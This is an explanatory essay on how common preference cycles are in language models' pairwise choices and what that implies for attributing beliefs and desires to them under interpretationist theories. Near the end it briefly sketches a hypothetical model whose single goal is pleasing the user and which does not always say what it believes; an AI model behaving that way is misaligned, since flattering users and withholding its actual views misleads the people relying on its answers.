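# How widespread incoherent preferences are in language models, and what that means for attributing mental states to them

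## Preference cycles, language models and the question of scope

A large language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers study what the models prefer by asking them to choose between two options, for many pairs of options. Sometimes the choices form a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked several models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

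A chooser has a preference cycle if, for example, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Such cycles interest philosophers of mind because it is hard to say what the chooser wants, and one well-known theory ties having beliefs and desires to behaving in a way that beliefs and desires explain well. A single cycle may be a mistake, so the dispute is over how common cycles are in a language model's choices and what that implies about whether the model has beliefs and desires at all.

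### Cycles, rankings and money pumps

The model picks the athlete (A) over the executive (B), B over the old woman (C), and C over A. A utility function assigns each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. The first two choices require A's number to be higher than B's and B's to be higher than C's, so A's must be higher than C's. The third choice requires the opposite, so a chooser with a preference cycle has no utility function. Reversing any one of the three choices would remove the contradiction, so we can't tell from the cycle alone which choice is anomalous.

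The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y. A utility function can represent preferences only if they are transitive and complete. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so a preference cycle violates it. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For a finite list of options, these two properties are also sufficient, because one can rank the options and number them from the bottom up. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 300, 7, 0.

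Ordinary people can have incomplete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Experiments on language models often rule out that answer by using a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two options. Chawla and colleagues forced a choice on all 1,225 pairs from each list of fifty items. The data then look complete whether or not each answer reflects a preference. There is some reason to doubt that every answer does, since the same researchers report that models frequently refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or state that they are picking at random.

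A habit of choosing by position can also produce a preference cycle. If a model always picks whichever option the prompt lists first, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A when the pairs are listed in that order, even though it has no preference among the three. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models with a strong position bias are more likely to show cycles. It still counts those cycles as incoherence, because the choices don't fit together whatever their cause. That is fair as a description of the choices, but the cause seems to matter more when asking whether the model has beliefs and desires, because the habit explains its choices better than any desire would.

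The traditional argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A and will pay $1 for any swap she prefers. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she pays each time. She ends up with A again but is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

A person could plausibly have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a professor weighing job offers. The professor prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate one at 5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at 6,000, because rank outweighs a small difference in pay. But the professor also prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the extra 1,000 dollars outweighs rank. A common objection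 to money-pump arguments is that a chooser who foresees the whole series of trades can decline to start. Gustafsson accepts this objection to the simple version of the argument, but constructs other versions that work even against a chooser with foresight.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that cycles are a fault, not whether the chooser has faulty preferences or none at all. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because she falls short of standards that apply to her, from a toaster, which is arational because no such standards apply to it. A language model whose choices form cycles could be either irrational or arational.

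### How a model arrives at an answer

Whether a model's answers form a cycle depends partly on how software turns probabilities into text. Simon Goldstein (2024), in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, imagines a model that is given the words "long explanations of AI are" and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It gives 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". Under greedy selection, the system always outputs the most likely token, "dull". Under sampling, it draws a token at random using these probabilities, and answers "dull" four times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature near zero amounts to greedy selection, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of models' stated preferences among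 destinations, found that the spread of answers grew with temperature in all six combinations of settings tested.

The choice between greedy selection and sampling makes a large difference to how often cycles appear. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C. Greedy selection yields the ranking A, B, C every time. If each answer is instead sampled once and independently, the three answers form a cycle 24 per cent of the time, barely below the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. With probabilities of 0.95, the figure falls to just under 5 per cent.

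A single round of answers is therefore weak evidence, so researchers usually work with the choice probability, which is how often a model picks one option over another. Chawla and colleagues estimate it by asking each question many times, in four wordings and with the options in both orders. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, take it directly from the probabilities of the first token in the answer. "The model prefers A to B" then commonly means that the model picks A more than half the time. A cycle among such majorities is more robust than a cycle among three single answers, and if the majorities come from one fixed prompt, it will persist under greedy selection.

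The same question can also get different answers for reasons other than sampling. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found high unreliability even at temperature zero, and points to tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which can change one token and therefore everything after it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that instead attributes most of the variation to changing server load, which alters how many requests the server processes together and therefore the result of the calculation.

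More important for preferences, a repeated question often differs slightly from the original. A model computes its probabilities from its whole context, which is all the text it receives, including earlier questions and answers. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the earlier conversation may therefore change the probabilities.

Training also affects the probabilities themselves. In pre-training, a model learns to match the patterns in a large body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model, often with human feedback. In the usual method, as Hofweber and colleagues describe it, people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores outputs. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. This may raise an option's probability from 0.6 to 0.95, and so remove many cycles that come from sampling, although a step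 is still needed to turn the probabilities into output.

In a reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps, then computes its answer from text that includes them. These steps may settle a choice between nearly equal options, or settle it differently from one run to the next. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that reasoning helped most where a model's choices were already partly coherent and least where they were most incoherent. Wasson and colleagues ran all five of their models without reasoning, so their results may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

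### From cycles to beliefs and desires

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its overall pattern of behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models and stress that it requires neither consciousness nor any particular inner machinery.

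An explanation can be good without covering every case. Suppose a model chooses between every pair of fifty options, making 1,225 choices, and the only inconsistency is one three-option cycle. A single utility function fits 1,224 of those choices, and "it wants the things near the top of this list" is still an excellent guide to what the model will pick. If coin tosses decided the 1,225 choices instead, one could still find the ranking that fits them best, but it would do no better than chance if the same pairs were presented again, so desires would explain nothing about the choices.

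Theories between these extremes differ in how much incoherence they tolerate. Some researchers set a strict test for particular abilities. Wasson and colleagues, for example, hold that if no ranking could have produced a set of moral choices, we can't conclude that the model weighed moral values in making them. They also rightly warn against inferring that a model weighed moral values just because a ranking could have produced its choices. A program that always picks the option earlier in the alphabet makes perfectly transitive choices, but it would be odd to credit it with values for that reason.

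Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text guarantees some preference cycles. He accepts that a model with a few local cycles can still have beliefs and desires, so he focuses on their scope, or how much of the model's preferences they affect. He leaves open how large that scope is for choices between actions, and thinks the answer depends largely on how uncertain models are about preferences and whether the rankings among which a model divides its probability mostly agree.

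### Three senses of "widespread"

Incoherence can be widespread across pairs of options, across topics, or across the conditions under which a model is questioned, and a model might do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Researchers can measure incoherence across pairs by keeping the subject and the way of asking fixed and counting the choices that don't fit any single ranking. The fifty-option example above concerns only incoherence across pairs. A low figure there wouldn't show that the model is coherent in general, since the fifty options might all be cities or all be jokes.

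Incoherence may be confined to certain subjects. *Incoherent Values?* found choices about religion and personal freedom less coherent than choices about life and species, and suggests that this is because training texts contain more real disagreement about religion and freedom. An interpretationist could respond by attributing desires to a model only in the areas where its choices are coherent.

A model can have no preference cycles under any one condition of asking and still rank the options differently when the wording, the order of the options, the temperature or the conversation so far changes. This makes the incoherence easy to miss. Wasson and colleagues had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, in six blocks of cases of decreasing severity, and then repeated the same pairs with the options in reverse order. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, the reversal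 changed either the ranking or the pattern of transitivity violations. Pooling each model's answers over all blocks and both orders concealed the problem. Four of the five models then had a transitive majority ranking, although only 36 of the 60 separate sets of choices were transitive.

### Four views

Goldstein holds that incoherence is built into next-word prediction and is probably common, and that this is a serious problem for the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. A rival view is that preferences are mostly coherent and become more so with scale. *AI Revealed Preferences* supports this view. It applied measures that Mazeika and colleagues used in 2025 to 20 models and found that the more capable ones made more transitive choices. Others expect coherence within a single conversation, or in the character that a model plays in it, but not in the underlying model. One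 can also deny that preference cycles decide whether a model has mental states, drawing on Lederman and Mahowald's point that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

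## How much incoherence interpretationism can tolerate

Interpretationists disagree about how well beliefs and desires have to explain a system's behaviour before it counts as having them. On the strictest version, a single preference cycle means the system has no desires. Most interpretationists tolerate far more incoherence, though they rarely say how much.

### The strict view

Goldstein describes a strict view based on mathematical results by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. On this view, having beliefs and desires just is having preferences that satisfy the axioms of decision theory. These axioms include transitivity and completeness, along with others about gambles. One of Savage's axioms implies that if two gambles pay the same amount when it rains, the size of that payment shouldn't affect which gamble the chooser prefers.

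The results in question are representation theorems. If a chooser's preferences satisfy all the axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function u (apart from the choice of zero and unit), such that the chooser prefers gamble f to gamble g if and only if

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)).

The sums run over the possible states of the world, s, and f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. Each side is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the strict view, P is all there is to the chooser's beliefs, and u is all there is to its desires.

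Ramsey's method shows how choices alone could reveal both a person's utilities and the probabilities she assigns to events. Say she prefers a bicycle to a pen, and we set their utilities at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a watch and a coin toss for the bicycle or the pen, the watch has a utility of 0.5. If she is also indifferent between a radio and a coin toss for the bicycle or the watch, the radio has a utility of 0.75. If she then finds the radio exactly as good as a gamble that gives her the bicycle if tomorrow is dry and the pen if it rains, she must think a dry day 75 per cent likely.

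A single cycle makes the construction impossible, because expected utilities are numbers and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. The theorem also doesn't cover a chooser that satisfies the axioms almost everywhere. On the strict view, the chooser with one three-option cycle among 1,225 choices has no desires at all, even about options outside the cycle, because no function represents its preferences as a whole. More permissive theories of choice don't help much. Goldstein points out that prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose under risk, also excludes cycles, and so does a theory that lets choosers give extra weight to bad outcomes.

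Almost nobody accepts the strict view, mainly because humans don't meet its standard. Many researchers think that human preferences are sometimes intransitive, although *Transitivity of preferences* argues that unambiguous evidence for this is lacking. But even if human preferences are transitive, they are sometimes incomplete. The person who can't choose between the pyramids and the giant panda violates completeness, and it would be absurd to conclude that she has no desires.

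### Davidson's comparison with length

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson gives a different reason for linking preference to transitivity. He compares attributing beliefs and desires to measuring length. "Longer than" is transitive, and without that we couldn't assign lengths to things. We also need a practical test of which of two things is longer, such as laying them side by side. Together, transitivity and the test imply that we will never find three rods where the first tests as longer than the second, the second as longer than the third, and the third as longer than the first.

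If we seem to find three such rods, we could give up transitivity, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could also decide that the test was bad, or that the rods weren't rigid and changed between comparisons. Davidson thinks nothing forces us to pick any one of these answers. The laws of measurement are part of our idea of a rigid object, and we adjust that idea, the laws and the tests to one another.

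The comparison also applies to preference cycles. We test whether a chooser prefers A to B by offering both and seeing which it picks. If its choices form a cycle, an interpreter can blame the test, since the chooser may tend to pick whichever option comes first, or suppose that the chooser changed its mind between questions. Either explanation is reasonable for an occasional cycle, but an interpreter who needs one for every third choice isn't measuring anything.

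Davidson asks only for "a large degree of consistency" in people, arguing that we need it before we can accuse anyone of a mistake. He says that "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about", but this still allows for plenty of ordinary confusion. If preference were exactly like length, he would be nearly as strict as the view he is often grouped with, because he holds that no item can have a consistent place in a ranking by length unless transitivity holds without exception.

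Practical measurement supports the milder reading. A carpenter who compares fifty planks by eye will probably get a few cycles among planks of almost the same length, and we would blame her eyesight rather than doubt that the planks have lengths. Cycles among planks that differ by a metre would be much stranger. So it matters how far apart the options in a cycle are, as well as how many cycles there are.

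### Lewis on the best fit

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposes six principles that an interpretation should meet. Under one of them, the Rationalization Principle, whatever Karl does should maximize expected utility according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. This sounds as demanding as Savage's decision theory, but Lewis requires an interpretation to meet his principles only "for the most part, more or less".

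Lewis also requires the ascribed beliefs and desires to be coherent enough for us to compare expected utilities, and then asks how closely Karl's behaviour matches them. A cycle in the behaviour makes the match worse, but we can still ascribe a coherent set of desires. A representation theorem, by contrast, starts from flawless preferences and constructs a utility function from them.

A cycle can still leave it unclear which desires to ascribe. If Karl picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, then the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each fit two of his three choices. Lewis accepts that there may be no fact about which of several imperfect interpretations is right, and he suggests a compulsive thief's confused desires as an example. If there are fifty options and the only cycle is among three neighbours, the three best rankings differ only in how they order those three. There would be a fact about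 nearly everything the chooser wants, but not about which of those three it wants most.

Interpretationism needs a requirement besides close fit, because close fit is too easy to achieve. If we counted tea-when-the-alternative-is-coffee and tea-when-the-alternative-is-milk as two options with separate utilities, every cycle would vanish, and some utility function would fit any behaviour. Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) argues that perverse interpretations could fit a person's behaviour and inner states as well as sensible ones do, so we should also prefer interpretations on which people think about fairly natural things and properties. Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree and trades it off against fit. Tea is presumably a more natural thing to want than tea-when-the-alternative-is-coffee, so an interpreter should often accept a few misfits rather than split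 the option in two.

The behaviour that has to fit is also much broader than any list of recorded choices. Lewis includes how the subject's states would work in other circumstances, and how they work in other creatures of the same kind. A chooser that was consistent over 1,225 choices could therefore still fail if slightly different questions would have led to inconsistent choices. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says that his original question was too individualistic. For a language model, it isn't obvious what the relevant kind is, though it might be copies of the same model or all models with a similar design.

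In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott collects Lewis's later remarks on how rational Karl has to be, and argues that critics often take Lewis to demand too much. Lewis wrote in 1994 that having beliefs and desires doesn't require being an ideally rational "homo economicus", and that everyday psychology credits people with only "a modicum of rationality". Elliott calls this near-enough rationality, meaning standards by which we would count as more rational than irrational overall, with room for error. This can't simply mean getting more than half of one's choices right, because someone who matched a ranking 51 per cent of the time would be very hard to distinguish from someone choosing by coin toss.

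### Noise, limits and irrational people

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how a pattern can be real despite exceptions. Dennett prints the same row of black and white bars several times with different amounts of random noise. The bars are easy to see through a little noise, but they become harder to make out as the noise increases, until nobody can see them. He counts a pattern as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every point, even if the description has to include a list of errors. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort, and that we can tell they are real because they let us predict what people will do.

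With fifty options, recording the 1,225 choices one at a time takes 1,225 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying a ranking of the options takes about 214 bits. If the chooser departs from its ranking at random in a proportion p of its choices, listing the exceptions takes about 1,225 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). When p is 10 per cent, the ranking and its exceptions together take just under 800 bits, about a third less than recording every choice. When p reaches about 26 per cent, using the ranking no longer saves any bits.

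That threshold depends on the number of options. With ten options there are only forty-five choices, and a ranking stops saving space once about 12 per cent of them depart from it. With many thousands of options, a ranking saves space until the choices are nearly random. A pattern that covers more behaviour can tolerate more noise, so no single percentage is the right limit for every experiment.

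But a pattern with a short description isn't necessarily a pattern of desire. For example, "it always picks the first option" describes some choosers very briefly without mentioning any desire. Dennett also accepts that two interpreters might see different patterns in the same person, each treating different behaviour as noise, with no deeper fact about who is right.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argues that if having beliefs required perfect consistency, no creature could have any, because checking a large set of beliefs for consistency can take an impossible amount of computation. He requires only that an agent take some of the actions that make sense given its beliefs and desires, and that it sometimes remove inconsistencies when they arise. Fifty options contain 19,600 groups of three, and nobody could keep all of them in mind while answering one question at a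 time. A count of cycles doesn't measure whether the chooser corrects them, yet a chooser that sees its own cycle and corrects it seems closer to having a real preference than one that sees the cycle and carries on.

Stephen Stich objected to tying belief to rationality. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), he discusses experiments in which people make elementary errors of logic and probability. Psychologists have little trouble saying what these people believe, and they could hardly have discovered the errors otherwise. This is a serious problem for the strict view, but less so for Lewis or Cherniak, who expect people to make mistakes. Davidson could reply that the experimenters still assume their subjects are sensible in many ways, including that they understand the instructions. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich argues that we ascribe beliefs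 to others based on their similarity to ourselves. If that is right, an error we might make ourselves counts less against attributing beliefs to a chooser than a bizarre error does, even if the bizarre error is rare.

### Three tests of tolerance

These writers give us at least three ways to judge whether a chooser is too incoherent. We can measure the share of its choices that match the ranking that fits them best. We can check whether the failures are in trivial preferences or central ones. Or we can look for an explanation of the failures and see whether the chooser could still have its desires if that explanation is right.

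Imagine that Ann and Ben each choose between every pair of the same fifty options, and that each of them breaks a ranking in about 120 of the 1,225 choices, just under 10 per cent. Ann's lapses are random. Ben's all concern one subject. Sixteen of the options are foods, and whenever both options are foods, Ben picks the one that his other choices place lower. For example, he picks soup over a concert and a concert over curry, but curry over soup. (If at least two other options separate each food from the next in his ranking, no other ranking fits his choices better.)

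Ann and Ben do equally well on the share test, because a single ranking fits about 90 per cent of each one's choices. This test is the closest to how researchers report coherence, and it is a sensible starting point. But it can't be sufficient, because the program that chooses alphabetically would get a perfect score.

The location test separates Ann from Ben, but the result depends on the subject of Ben's incoherence. If his only problem is with food, most people would say that he has desires but is inconsistent about food. If the sixteen foods were instead outcomes in which people live or die, his score would be the same, but we would be much less willing to say what he wants, because so many other preferences depend on whether he cares about people dying. Ann's lapses affect every subject a little, so she looks worse than Ben if his subject is trivial and better if it is central. Lederman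 and Mahowald allow for both how widespread the inconsistency is and how central its subject is when they say that interpretationism is sensitive to the "prevalence and depth" of inconsistency.

A list of failures isn't enough to apply the explanation test. Goldstein imagines an organism that has a 95 per cent chance of maximizing expected utility in any decision and a 5 per cent chance of choosing at random. He thinks the best account of this creature is that it more or less maximizes expected utility, and that an interpretationist can credit it with beliefs and desires. He says the same of a creature that would maximize expected utility if not for a few particular biases. Ann resembles the first creature, and Ben might resemble the second. Once we know about Ben's exception, we can predict him better than we can predict Ann. Describing his choices takes about 260 bits, against just under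 800 for hers.

But that depends on why Ben reverses the foods. Suppose somebody has wrongly told him that the labels on the foods are swapped, so he expects to get the food he doesn't pick. Then he has ordinary desires and a false belief, and nothing is wrong with his preferences. Suppose instead that he makes the same choices by reading every answer off a card that somebody else wrote. The card explains both the 90 per cent of his choices that fit a ranking and the 10 per cent that don't, so we no longer need his desires to explain any of them.

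Lederman and Mahowald illustrate this difference with people and ELIZA, an early chatbot. People shiver and make slips of the tongue, and we explain this biologically without concluding that they have no desires. But a table of stored responses explains ELIZA's behaviour, including its mistakes, better than beliefs would. Goldstein argues that language models fail the explanation test in the same way, since token probabilities account for both their coherent and incoherent answers.

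A lower-level explanation can't always displace desires, or physics would already have displaced ours. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers, and its ease of use, combined. Atomic physics would predict whether a friend will buy a cup of coffee more accurately than "she wants coffee" does, but nobody could do the calculation. Ben's card does displace his desires, because it is easy to read.

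The explanation test seems the most informative of the three, but also the easiest to abuse, because someone determined to find desires can always invent a hidden bias or a change of mind to explain away a failure. Such an explanation needs to predict something else as well. For example, if Ben believes that the labels are reversed, he should be surprised when the soup he picked arrives. Lederman and Mahowald similarly object to explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire.

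### Threshold or degree

None of these writers gives a percentage of coherent choices above which a chooser has desires. Lederman and Mahowald come closest to describing where attribution fails. They imagine a model that invents the claim that a French historian called Lu teaches at Harvard. It may still be useful to say that the model believes this, because we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, at some point attributing a belief about Lu would explain nothing. If its answers about everything were like that, it would have no beliefs at all. Their verdict is yes or no, but it depends on how consistent the model's answers are, which is a matter of degree.

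We could naturally say that a chooser in the middle "partly" has desires. This could mean several things, but it shouldn't mean that the desires are weak. A utility function already represents how strongly someone wants each thing, and a person can be fully coherent about things she barely cares about.

Coherence about only some subjects could mean that the chooser has desires about those subjects and not others. Ben would then have desires about concerts and holidays but none about which of two foods to have. This description does not fit Lewis's approach as well as it may seem to. Elliott points out that Lewis often treated a whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, because everyday psychology gives little guidance on how to divide it. On that approach, Ben has one system of desires that fits him imperfectly. The two descriptions predict the same choices, but they can disagree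 about whether a chooser has any desires. If a chooser is coherent about three subjects and chaotic about thirty, someone who attributes desires subject by subject can credit it with three small sets of desires, while someone who judges the system as a whole may have to say that it has none.

Partial desire could also mean that some of the chooser's desires are indeterminate. In the single-cycle example, all the equally good interpretations agree that the chooser wants the option at the top of the list, but they disagree about the order of three neighbouring options. On this view, the chooser definitely has the desires on which the interpretations agree, and there is no fact about the rest. As incoherence grows, the interpretations agree on less, perhaps until they agree on nothing significant. This seems to be the clearest way to understand partial desire, because it needs no new notion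 of a half-true belief or desire.

Alternatively, attribution could come in degrees, so that a chooser with a 90 per cent fit has desires to a greater extent than one with a 70 per cent fit. Interpretationists have some reason to like this, since they think there is no further fact behind the quality of the explanation. But the ranking of two choosers can depend on whether we compare the share of failures, their location or their explanation, as it does with Ann and Ben. A single scale would have to weigh these factors against each other, and it is hard to see what would determine the weights.

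Recent work hasn't settled how much incoherence interpretationism can tolerate. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) calls instability under small changes of prompt potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They say the interpretationist case is weaker if an agent's apparent goals are a "patchwork" left by training and instructions instead of one coherent set, but they don't say how much patchwork would defeat it. They also sketch a reply: a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give varying answers because it doesn't always say what it believes. Like the apple's desire to fall, this goal would fail the explanation test unless it predicted which answers would change, and for whom.

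Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no fact about whether our concepts apply to them. We might then do better to ask which concepts to adopt, and the answer could depend on what we want them for. Goldstein and Levinstein note that beliefs and desires matter both for understanding how an agent behaves and, on some theories, for whether it can be harmed. A ranking that fits 90 per cent of a model's choices is useful for predicting the next one. But before concluding that frustrating the desires in that ranking would harm the model, one might reasonably want a better fit, or at least a better explanation of the other 10 per cent.

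## The view that incoherence is built into language models and widespread

Goldstein argues that more data and computing power will never make a language model's choices fully coherent. An agent compares actions by how good it expects their results to be, while a language model compares descriptions of actions by how likely they are to come next in a text. He thinks that likelihood has the wrong structure to stand in for value, so a model that answers questions separately will sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. His argument assumes that the model's token probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, and that the model divides its probability among several answers.

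### Token probabilities that follow meaning

Goldstein calls his assumption about meaning "semantic coherence". A model is semantically coherent if its probability for an answer depends on how likely it takes the proposition in question to be. If it gives a probability of 0.7 to "yes" after "Is A true?", it must also give 0.7 to "no" after "Is A not true?". If it gives 0.8 to "yes" for A and 0.8 to "yes" for B, it can't give 1 to "yes" for "A and B", because two claims can't be more likely together than either is alone. If the model also gives some probability to remarks like "Your question is strange", we look only at how it divides the rest between "yes" and "no".

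Actual models often fall short of this. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model learns from its training text that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, but can't say who the first woman to travel to space was. GPT-4 had this problem much less than GPT-3. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama model on choices between gambles. It found that the models' choices could depend on how the gambles were written, with probabilities as fractions or percentages and prizes with or without a dollar sign.

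Goldstein treats semantic coherence as an ideal because, he argues, reasoning that ignores what sentences mean can't reliably lead from truths to further truths. He therefore concludes only that if a model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, its answers won't be. We can't infer from this how often existing models make circular choices, because their token probabilities aren't fully coherent in this way.

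### From uncertain answers to losing bets

Goldstein begins with plain factual questions. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each. Semantic coherence then requires a probability of 0.8 for "A or B". Under greedy selection, the model denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B", which is inconsistent. Some philosophers think people can reasonably talk like this, because an assertion need only be the speaker's best guess on the question asked.

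The same thing happens when the model estimates chances. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model gives 0.4 to the hypothesis that A is 30 per cent likely and B 40 per cent, 0.3 to the hypothesis that A is 10 per cent likely and B 20 per cent, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that A is 20 per cent likely and B 10 per cent. Under greedy selection it outputs "30 per cent" for A and "40 per cent" for B. But it also outputs "30 per cent" for "A or B", which is less than its estimate for B alone, because "A or B" is 30 per cent likely under the last two hypotheses and their combined probability is 0.6. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and put A at 21 per cent, B at 25 and "A or B" at 46, which is consistent.

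The model loses money if it bets on these answers. It will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $40 for a similar bet on B, and it will sell a similar bet on "A or B" for $30. These trades leave it down $40. If A or B turns out true, it wins $100 on one bet and owes $100 on another, and if neither does, no bet pays out, so it loses $40 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The defence of best guesses doesn't help here, because it is a theory about what to say, and accepting a bet is an action.

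### A cycle from four rankings

For preferences, Goldstein imagines offering the model two of three actions, A, B and C, and asking which it would prefer to perform. He supposes that the model's probabilities come from four possible rankings of the actions. The table shows how much each ranking contributes to each choice.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
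| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under greedy selection, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. (Goldstein's text gives the total probability of rankings with A above B as 0.8. The correct figure is 0.6, which is enough because the argument needs only a majority.) Every ranking in the table is transitive, and the model's probabilities satisfy semantic coherence. The cycle appears only because the model chooses between the options in each pair separately.

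This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that just three people with different rankings can produce a cyclic majority. The model in the table is like ten voters, four with the first ranking and two with each of the others.

In this example the three options are also about equally good. If an option scores 2 for first place in a ranking, 1 for second and 0 for third, then A, B and C each average 1 across the rankings. So a chooser who averaged its hypotheses, like the person estimating chances above, would be indifferent among the three. This scoring assumes equal gaps between places, and other scores would break the tie. Still, the cycle looks more like a carpenter's mistakes in comparing planks of nearly equal length than like confusion about which of two very different things is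 better.

Sampling can produce a cycle with only two rankings. Suppose the model divides its probability between ABC and BCA. If it draws on ABC when choosing between A and B, it picks A. It picks B over C under either ranking. If it then draws on BCA when choosing between C and A, it picks C. Goldstein's claim that any two rankings are enough is almost right. ABC and BAC can't generate a three-option cycle, because they disagree only about A and B and both put C last. But the model might still pay to swap B for A and later pay to swap back, so a dealer could profit.

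Goldstein describes sampling as even worse than greedy selection. Sampling can produce a cycle with less disagreement among the rankings, but it doesn't necessarily produce cycles more often. If ABC has probability *p* and BCA has the rest, three independent answers form a cycle with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25 per cent when the rankings are equally likely and 9 per cent when *p* is 0.9. In the four-ranking example, greedy selection produces a cycle every time, while sampling produces one 28 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

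### How far he expects incoherence to spread

Goldstein expects the patterns behind these examples to be "utterly ordinary". Models learn from text by people who disagree, so the most accurate prediction usually divides probability among several continuations. Training also often penalizes extreme predictions, to keep the model from fitting its data too closely. He thinks more computing power won't change this, because a good predictor of varied text should remain uncertain about the next word.

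He thinks inconsistency will be quite widespread in models' factual claims, because almost any uncertainty about simple claims will clash with some compound claim. He finds it harder to judge how widespread incoherence is in choices between actions, and leaves that question open. So although he says intransitive preferences are guaranteed, he doesn't claim to show that most of a model's preferences are affected.

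Uncertainty about the next word is also weaker evidence of uncertainty about how to rank outcomes than it may seem. A model can reasonably be unsure whether "long explanations of AI are" will be followed by "dull" or "fascinating", because people would finish the sentence differently. That doesn't mean the model would be unsure whether to prefer winning $100 to losing $100.

### Uncertainty without cycles

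Goldstein says that a cycle is guaranteed once a model divides its probability over enough rankings, but the number of rankings can't be what matters. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the model ranks them by a weighted lottery. It draws the top option with a probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining two in the same way. All six rankings are possible. ABC has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or about 0.33. BAC has 0.25, ACB 0.17, CAB 0.10, BCA 0.08 and CBA 0.07.

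This model uses all six possible rankings, and its most probable ranking has a lower probability than the most probable one in Goldstein's example. It is also semantically coherent, since all its choice probabilities come from one distribution over rankings. But the model chooses A over B with a probability of 0.6, B over C with 0.67 and A over C with 0.75, so greedy selection always yields the ranking ABC. The same construction works for any number of options. A cycle appears only if the rankings disagree in a particular way, and Goldstein gives no reason to think that a model's rankings usually do.

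Semantic coherence also limits how strong a cycle can be. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three steps "A over B, B over C, C over A", so the probabilities of the three steps can add up to at most 2, an average of two-thirds. If the favoured option in every forced choice had more than two-thirds of the probability, semantic coherence would rule out cycles under greedy selection. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A with a probability of 0.95 each time would be incoherent, but it wouldn't illustrate Goldstein's mechanism, because its token probabilities would already violate the semantic coherence he assumes.

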